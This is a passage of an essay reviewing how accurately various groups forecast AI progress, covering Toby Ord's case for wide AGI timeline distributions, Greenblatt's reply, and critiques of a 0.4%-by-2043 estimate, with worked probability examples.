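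Most forecasters expected little early effect on employment or economic output, and they were right. The AI Digest respondents overestimated the public's reaction. They predicted that 2% of Americans would name computers or technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but about 0.6% did. The pattern was similar in an earlier forecasting tournament on Metaculus, where Open Philanthropy found that participants had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators.

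### Which groups did best

In Todd's ranking, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. For near-term products that leaders promised in six months, a forecast of six to eighteen months would have been fairly accurate. Many of the same leaders have also predicted human-level AI by some date between 2026 and 2029, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, and most of those dates have not yet passed.

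The order of the other groups has changed over time. In 2025, LEAP's superforecasters expected slightly less progress than its experts did. By spring 2026, they expected an eight-hour time horizon in 2028, two years earlier than the experts did, while the public expected it in 2037. Superforecasters had also raised their estimate of AI's impact on society about twice as much as the experts had. They may have started with less knowledge of AI and caught up.

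Skill at forecasting seems to help with AI, though less than with other subjects. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly*, an article in the magazine *Asterisk*, compares Metaculus's forecasts with Laplace's rule, a simple formula for estimating probabilities from repeated trials. Metaculus beat the rule by 1.25 points across all its questions and by 0.88 on those about AI, though the AI questions may have been harder.

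Company leaders' forecasts may have done well because progress sped up during these 18 months, rather than because the leaders had superior insight. Anyone who always predicts fast progress would have scored well in this period, but much worse if progress had slowed. Leaders see unreleased models before other people do, but they also have a reason to predict fast progress because they have products to sell and money to raise.

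### Agreeing on benchmarks but not on AGI

Epoch AI compared the AI Digest respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 with those who expected it later. The first group tended to predict higher benchmark scores. The second group's predictions were slightly more accurate, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

Someone who expects AGI late can still expect benchmark scores to rise quickly, because they may doubt that the scores are much evidence about AGI. Epoch AI cites this doubt as a crucial difference between Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, who had a median of about 2031 for AGI, and Ege Erdil, who expected to wait decades. If two forecasters both predict 40% on FrontierMath and the best model scores 40.7%, the result doesn't show whose AGI date is more likely to be right.

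RE-Bench is a set of seven machine learning problems, scored so that 1 matches a baseline set by human experts. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was 1.1, and the best AI scored 1.13. AI had beaten the experts' baseline, as predicted, but people still ran AI research. The problems were tidy and gave quick feedback, whereas real projects can involve millions of lines of code and several strands of work at once.

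Dwarkesh Patel has said that models become more impressive at the rate people with short timelines predict, but more useful at the rate people with long timelines predict. Epoch AI thinks the survey largely supports this, except that revenue grew faster than either side expected. Customers who spend tens of billions of dollars on models must find them useful, but they may be getting a great deal of help with narrow tasks, and Erdil's doubts are about the rest of the job.

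Better tests would use work without a clear score. Wiblin describes experiments in which AI models manage a real café and a shop, dealing with staff, suppliers and government paperwork, and finds that the models still struggle. Lifland and Erdil would probably disagree about how soon such a business could run without human help, so forecasting when that will happen would be more informative than another forecast about FrontierMath.

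### From eighteen months to ten years

The AI Impacts surveys offer the best evidence on whether accuracy over a few years extends to longer periods. In 2016, researchers predicted dates for 32 milestones. When Alexander scored the predictions in 2023, six milestones had come later than expected and six earlier, and most errors were small. The respondents had correctly predicted that AI would be able to write a passable high school history essay in 2023.

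The 2022 survey used the same questions, and its forecasts were very inaccurate. Nine milestones came earlier than the researchers expected and none came later. ChatGPT achieved five of the nine within three months, though the researchers had expected them to take four to ten years. They also predicted that AI would reach World Series level at poker in 2027, but it had already done so in 2019.

Alexander suspects that respondents mostly pick a number of years that sounds right, such as five to ten years for something that seems moderately hard, regardless of when they are asked. In 2016 this happened to match what followed, so the respondents looked prescient. But by 2022 the same habit led respondents to predict the late 2020s for things that were months away or already done.

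The 2016 group expected AI to prove theorems good enough for top mathematics journals in 2066, but AI was doing so by 2026, 40 years earlier. The group's seven-year forecast about essays had been accurate.

Small differences in the rate of progress also matter more over time. If the time horizon might be doubling every seven months or every four, the two trends differ by a factor of about four after 18 months, which is within the error of some of METR's measurements. But if AGI required a fixed number of doublings and were ten years away at the slower rate, it would be less than six years away at the faster one. A forecast that was nearly right for 18 months could therefore still miss the arrival of AGI by about four years, even if the rate stayed constant.

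Growth rates can also change, as Anthropic's revenue shows. Wiblin calculated that it had been growing 85-fold a year and would equal world output in early 2028 at that pace. He meant this to illustrate how extreme the growth was, not as a forecast. Annualized revenue was $47 billion in May 2026. The trend would have taken it past $200 billion by September, but it reached about $65 billion, a growth rate of about 2.6-fold a year.

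Forecasters may now be overreacting to the latest news. Wiblin admits he had just explained why people's AGI dates were moving later when the mood reversed. In *‘I was seriously wrong’*, Croxton (November 2026) reported experts' warnings that superintelligence might arrive the following year. Forecasters who were too slow in 2025 have good reason to adjust their estimates of current progress, but not to move every date earlier by the same proportion, especially if their doubts concern abilities that no benchmark measures.

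### Whether the errors favour a paradigm

Most of the surprises came from language models with more computing power and more reinforcement learning. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and thought they needed another decade. Two months later he said he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. Wiblin could find no progress between the two statements on continual learning or world models, which critics had said agents needed. As far as he could tell, the models had become less likely to make a mistake at each step, so they could finish longer tasks.

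In *On being wrong about AI*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson says that he failed to foresee what scaling neural networks would do. He adds that Eliezer Yudkowsky didn't foresee it either and seemed to expect somebody to find a revolutionary "key". Yet the one success in the AI Forecast Ledger is Yudkowsky's forecast that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. He was right about when AI would gain this ability, even though he doubted the method that produced it.

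These results should raise *p*, the probability that the present approach suffices for AGI, for anyone who had expected it to stall. The size of the increase depends on how likely they thought such results were if the approach didn't suffice. A hypothetical forecaster who started with *p* at 60%, and gave this year's mathematical results a 10% chance if the present approach suffices and a 5% chance if it doesn't, should raise *p* to 75%. For someone like Erdil or Steven Byrnes, who can accept that AI will do very well on precisely stated problems and still lack something else AGI needs, the two chances are closer together and *p* rises less.

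The Riemann hypothesis no longer works as Armstrong and Sotala's example of a problem that steady work can't be relied on to solve, because developers spent years improving general-purpose models that then helped supply the insight. But Armstrong and Sotala also noted a difference between the hypothesis and AGI. Mathematicians had known exactly what they needed to prove since the 19th century, whereas nobody can state which ideas AGI still needs, if any.

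## Toby Ord's case for wide distributions, and the limits of confidence

A forecaster's good record on benchmarks and revenue is only weak evidence for their AGI date. In *Broad Timelines*, his March 2026 essay for Forethought, Toby Ord argues that most people should hold a distribution wide enough to include most informed opinion, and plan for the whole range, rather than pick a side.

### The argument from disagreement

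Ord's reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Well-informed people disagree about when AI will transform the world. They have all changed their minds as evidence came in, and they still disagree.
2. When two equally well-informed people disagree, each has about an even chance of being the one who sees more clearly. Anyone with a narrow distribution is giving the others almost no chance of being right.
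3. Most of the experts aren't very sure themselves.
4. A reasonable forecaster should therefore spread probability from the next year or two to many decades away.

Individual experts' forecasts span wide ranges, which surprises people who know only their headline dates. Daniel Kokotajlo is a leading advocate of short timelines, but his early-2026 forecast for TED-AI had a median of 2030 and an 80% interval that stretched past 2050. Epoch AI collected the leading forecasts of transformative AI in 2023, and every one had an 80% interval at least 50 years wide. That year Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil also forecast when AI could replace 99% of current fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but their curves had the same shape and overlapped a great deal. Ord thinks simply mixing the three would be a reasonable approach.

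Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years and about a one in five chance within five years. He gave the same median in a July 2026 interview. He said that AI keeps mastering one benchmark after another, but nobody knows how many more there are. He added that recent leaps have come mostly in work that a computer can check. An AI learning by trial and error might have to run 100,000 unprofitable cafés before it could run a profitable one. Even so, he couldn't rule out transformative AI within nine months.

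Ord's argument counts against confidence in both early and late arrival. In February 2025 Dario Amodei wrote that AI equivalent to a country of geniuses would come "almost certainly no later than 2030". At the time, Erdil's median forecast for the full automation of remote work was 2045. The two events differ, but Amodei's "almost certainly" still implies that Erdil is very unlikely to be right about the pace of progress.

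Ord thinks some of the disagreement is only about emphasis. One person warns that AI could transform the world within a few years, and another answers that 10 to 20 years is more likely. Both statements are true under Ord's distribution.

### Averaging two forecasts

Suppose two invented forecasters give these chances for the same event, TED-AI:

| By the end of | First forecaster | Second forecaster | Average |
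|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 0% | 5% |
| 2030 | 50% | 6% | 28% |
| 2035 | 75% | 20% | 47.5% |
| 2040 | 85% | 35% | 60% |
| 2050 | 92% | 50% | 71% |
| 2070 | 96% | 70% | 83% |
| 2100 | 98% | 85% | 91.5% |

The two forecasters' medians are 2030 and 2050. Their averaged distribution reaches 50% around the end of 2036, earlier than the 2040 midpoint, and 60% by 2040. The combined median is earlier than the midpoint because the first forecaster puts a lot of probability on a few early years, while the second spreads it thinly over a century.

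Averaging the medians also hides the width of the averaged distribution, whose 80% interval runs from 2028 to about 2095. That is more than three times as wide as the first forecaster's interval, which ends around 2048. The average of the medians can even be a year that both forecasters rule out, as it would be if one were certain that AGI would arrive in 2028–2032 and the other in 2048–2052.

The average also shows how to revise a forecast. The second forecaster gives an 80% chance that 2035 will end without TED-AI, and the first gives only 25%. If that happens, someone who had trusted them equally should then give the second about 76% of the weight (80 parts in 105), just as a failed prediction shifts weight between paradigms.

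### Are the forecasters independent?

Averaging forecasts works well when the forecasters share most of their evidence, but it produces too wide a distribution when their evidence is separate. Suppose two people start with a 50% probability of early arrival, and each finds a different piece of evidence that favours it by four to one. Each ends up at 80%, and so does their average. But someone who knew both pieces would have odds of sixteen to one, or 94%.

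AGI forecasters are much closer to the first situation. They study the same measurements of computing power and task length, and they read one another's work. Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasting groups and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same mistakes. Wiblin (2026) describes an example from 2025. Short timelines became popular across the AI world early that year, after OpenAI's first reasoning models, but by the end of the year forecasts were later than they had been before those models came out.

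Greenblatt usually publishes forecasts close to what he would believe without deferring to anyone, because otherwise people end up deferring to views that are themselves based on deference. Taking other experts into account makes his distribution a bit wider and his median later.

So agreement among forecasters shouldn't make anyone very confident, and three forecasters who read each other's work provide less evidence than three independent ones. The average of their distributions may even be too narrow, because it covers their disagreements but not the chance that they are all wrong in the same way.

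The second step of Ord's argument is easier to attack. It applies to people who are equally well placed to judge, and a researcher who has seen an unreleased model isn't in the same position as a superforecaster who hasn't. Ord answers that the people who disagree come from many fields and use kinds of evidence and rules of thumb that no single person can judge well. That is a good reason not to dismiss them, but it doesn't require giving them all the same weight.

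### Better records and newer evidence

Weighting forecasters by their past accuracy works well on short-range questions. Sarma and colleagues call extending it to long-range questions an open problem, since no AGI forecast has yet come true or failed in a way that allows scoring.

If the first forecaster in the table had given this year's results a 60% chance and the second had given them 20%, the first would deserve 75% of the weight. The combined median would move from the end of 2036 to the middle of 2033, but there would still be an 18.5% chance of arrival after 2050. If the results were benchmark scores, they would justify a smaller change.

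METR's report on Anthropic appeared after Ord's essay and bears more directly on the question. If we assume, for illustration, that the acceleration METR measured was three times as likely if transformative AI is coming within Ord's five years as if it isn't, his chance of arrival in that period rises from 20% to 43%, and his median moves from 2038 to about 2033. The chance that it is more than a century away falls only from 10% to 7%. Strong evidence of rapid progress can therefore move the median by five years and still leave the late end of the interval many decades away.

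A narrower distribution is easier to defend for automated AI research, which is closer to what METR measured. The AI Futures forecasters all think a Superhuman AI Researcher is likely in 2027, but they put between a third and two-thirds of their probability on TED-AI arriving in 2028 or later.

A wide distribution isn't automatically the honest choice either. Almost any outcome would fall between 3 and 100 years from now, so Ord's interval is very hard to prove wrong. A fairer test is how much probability he gave to the period when transformative AI arrives. If it arrives by 2031, people who gave that a 60% chance will have made a better forecast than Ord, and they will have had more reason to prepare.

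### Greenblatt's reply

Ord wants governments to do more to guard against AGI arriving early. He is less sure that people already working on AI safety should do more, because some of them may be planning as if it will arrive early, not just guarding against the possibility. New research fields, organisations and books take years to have an effect, but under Ord's distribution a five-year project has only about a one-in-five chance of being too late.

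Greenblatt agreed that timelines should be wide, but argued that most people should still aim their work at early arrival, partly because he gave full automation of AI research maybe a 25% chance within two and a half years and 50% within five. He also thinks that work aimed at early arrival does more good, because fewer people are doing it, the world will look more like today's, and he expects an early arrival to be more dangerous. He argues that such work usually remains useful if AI comes late, while work designed for a late arrival transfers less well to an early one.

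A simple model separates the two parts of the disagreement. Let *q* be the chance of early arrival. Let *L* be the good that early-targeted work does if arrival is early, divided by the good that late-targeted work does if arrival is late. If each kind of work is useless in the other case, aiming early is better when

*q* × *L* > 1 − *q*

With *q* at 20%, early-targeted work has to be more than four times as valuable as late-targeted work. With *q* at 50%, it only has to be more valuable. If early-targeted work would still be half as valuable as late-targeted work in a late world, both thresholds halve.

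Ord's and Greenblatt's figures of 20% and 50% refer to different events, so the gap between them doesn't show how much the two men disagree. Much of the dispute is about *L*. In July Ord said that losing 20% or even 50% of a long project's expected value is a small loss if the project would otherwise do 10 or 100 times as much good. Greenblatt could accept Ord's whole distribution and still give his own advice if work aimed at early arrival is valuable enough.

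### A 0.4% chance by 2043

The most detailed case for near-certainty that AGI won't come soon is *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), which Allyn-Feuer and Sanders entered in a contest run by Open Philanthropy. They define "transformative AGI" as AI that can do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at human cost or less. This demanding definition excludes superhuman AI that costs too much to run and cheap AI with large gaps in its abilities.

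They listed ten conditions and estimated the chance of each, assuming the earlier ones held:

| Condition, by 2043 | Chance |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| AI can learn tasks faster than people do | 40% |
| Running it costs under $25 an hour for the work of one person | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows enormously | 46% |
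| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% |
| Wars don't derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% |
| Economic depressions don't derail progress | 95% |
| **All ten** | **0.4%** |

The five technical conditions multiply to 1.1%, and the chance of avoiding all five kinds of derailment is 38%, which gives 0.4% overall. No single condition's estimate looks extreme, but ten that average about 58% are enough to produce a result this small. This is why Sanders said the result came from their uncertainty about each part and not from overconfidence.

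Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, objected that several of these conditions can make up for one another. Very efficient algorithms need fewer chips, and a cleverer AI can manage with worse robots. He compared the method to estimating the chance that the sum of five random quantities will be above its average by requiring all five to be high. If each is as likely to be high as low, this gives 1 in 32 instead of the correct answer, one half, because it leaves out every case in which a large value offsets a small one.

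The conditions may also be more closely linked than the estimates allow. In an invented example, progress is fast in 20% of possible futures, where each of five conditions has a 90% chance, and slow in the rest, where each has a 32.5% chance. Overall, each condition has a 44% chance. Multiplying the five 44% chances together gives 1.6%, but the real chance that all five conditions hold is about 12%, nearly all of it from the fast futures. Correct estimates, each assuming that the earlier conditions held, would rise from 44% for the first condition to 86% for the fifth, because each condition that holds makes a fast future more likely.

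Allyn-Feuer and Sanders knew about this problem and didn't treat the conditions as independent. Sanders said their figure for chips and electricity would have been far below 46% if they hadn't assumed that the earlier conditions held. But they may not have adjusted enough. One critic noted that their 30% chance of derailment by war rested largely on the concentration of the world's chip production in Taiwan, although the fifth condition already assumes that chip production expands enormously. Sanders called this "a great criticism" and accepted that the figure might be too high.

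The same critic pointed out that the list contains five kinds of event that could delay AGI and none that could bring it forward. He suggested three: an international race, an expensive AGI that makes the remaining scientific breakthroughs, and a large increase in investment. If each has a 5% chance of offsetting the delays so that AGI arrives by 2043, the total probability rises from 0.4% to about 14%. Even at 1% each, it rises to about 3%. Sanders agreed that including such cases was reasonable and led to much higher probabilities.

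For Christiano, the bigger disagreement was about automated research, which would "radically shorten timelines to AGI". AI that could do only research might still design the robots, chips and algorithms that the other conditions require. Sanders also thought their main disagreement was probably about how fast AI would improve itself, but he expected research to run short of computing power even if labour became free. Other paradigms could offer further routes to AGI. For example, the brain-like method that Steven Byrnes expects would need so little computing power that the conditions about running costs and chip production would hardly matter.

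The 16% for the third condition came partly from an estimate that imitating a single firing of a brain synapse takes about a million arithmetic operations. Sanders said he could be persuaded to lower this estimate by a factor of 10 to 100, which would add 10 to 20 percentage points to the 16%. The total probability would still be only 0.65–0.9%, because every condition has to hold.

Ord's argument is especially damaging to an estimate this low. Suppose Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had given their own analysis 90% weight and given the other 10% to a forecaster who put the chance at 40%. Their overall estimate would have been 4.4%, eleven times as high. Anyone who ends up at 0.4% has to be almost certain that no better analysis gives a substantially higher figure.

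Some of their confidence may still be justified because the event they forecast is so demanding. Sanders said they would have given higher probabilities for AI as smart as people, or for AI that more than doubled world output, and called himself very bullish about AI progress. Quoting their 0.4% as the chance of TED-AI by 2043 would misstate their claim.

### What can justify confidence

In their April 2026 review of forecasting methods, Sarma and colleagues rate how robust several kinds of evidence are. They give "high" to trends in computing power, to investment, and to the general movement of forecasts towards earlier dates, "medium" to the continuation of scaling laws, and "low" to predictions of specific years. The ratings measure how consistent and independent the evidence is, not how accurate a forecast based on it would be. They are judgements, but they fit the cases above, in which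 forecasters agree far more on the direction of change than on the year.

A forecaster who wants more confidence than that should begin by defining the event precisely. Ord's essay is open to criticism here because it gives three different examples of transformative AI: AI that could take over the world, AI that has made half of people permanently unemployable, and AI that has doubled the pace of technological progress. Readers objected that these could happen years apart. Ord replied that a stricter definition, such as replacing 99% of remote jobs, would make the forecast depend on the last 1% of jobs, which hardly matters for planning. That is a fair defence of using a vague event to decide what to do, but some of the width in his distribution then comes from the definition. He also calls Kokotajlo's TED-AI forecast a forecast of transformative AI when he divides it by presidential terms.

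A forecast also depends on the weights given to different paradigms. Sarma and colleagues associate the view that today's methods are enough with dates from the late 2020s to the early 2030s. They associate the view that AI needs a few targeted innovations with the mid-2030s to the 2040s, and the view that deep learning has fundamental limits with the 2050s or later. A forecaster who gives these three views weights of 60%, 25% and 15% has a median no later than the early 2030s. Changing the weights to 30%, 40% and 30% moves the median to the mid-2030s or the 2040s. Two people who publish their weights can see whether they disagree about the paradigm or about how fast it will progress.

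The model behind the date also needs testing, preferably by people who didn't build it. Sarma and colleagues found that nobody had systematically replicated Cotra's model or Davidson's, although both have influenced governments and companies. They recommend teams whose job is to look for flaws in the leading models, and forecasting tournaments on milestones 6 to 24 months away. Those milestones would be useful for AGI forecasting only if the models' predictions about them differ, because a result that every model predicts can't justify more confidence in any of them.

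Forecasts can also change what they predict. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's Law. The observation that the number of components on a chip keeps doubling became a target for the whole industry, and Gordon Moore himself called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". A widely believed early date for AGI could attract investment that helps make it come true, or alarm governments into slowing development. A forecaster should state which of these responses the forecast takes into account.

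Finally, a forecaster should publish revisions with their dates and reasons. Nobody with a sound forecast should be able to predict which way it will move next. Someone at 40% who thinks next year's figure is equally likely to be 40% or 60% should already be at 50%. A long run of revisions in one direction, like those on Metaculus between 2020 and 2025, can come from repeated surprises in the evidence or from forecasters adjusting too little each time. Kokotajlo's dates moved later after 2023 and then earlier in 2026. Because he published them along the way, readers can compare each change with the evidence he gave for it.
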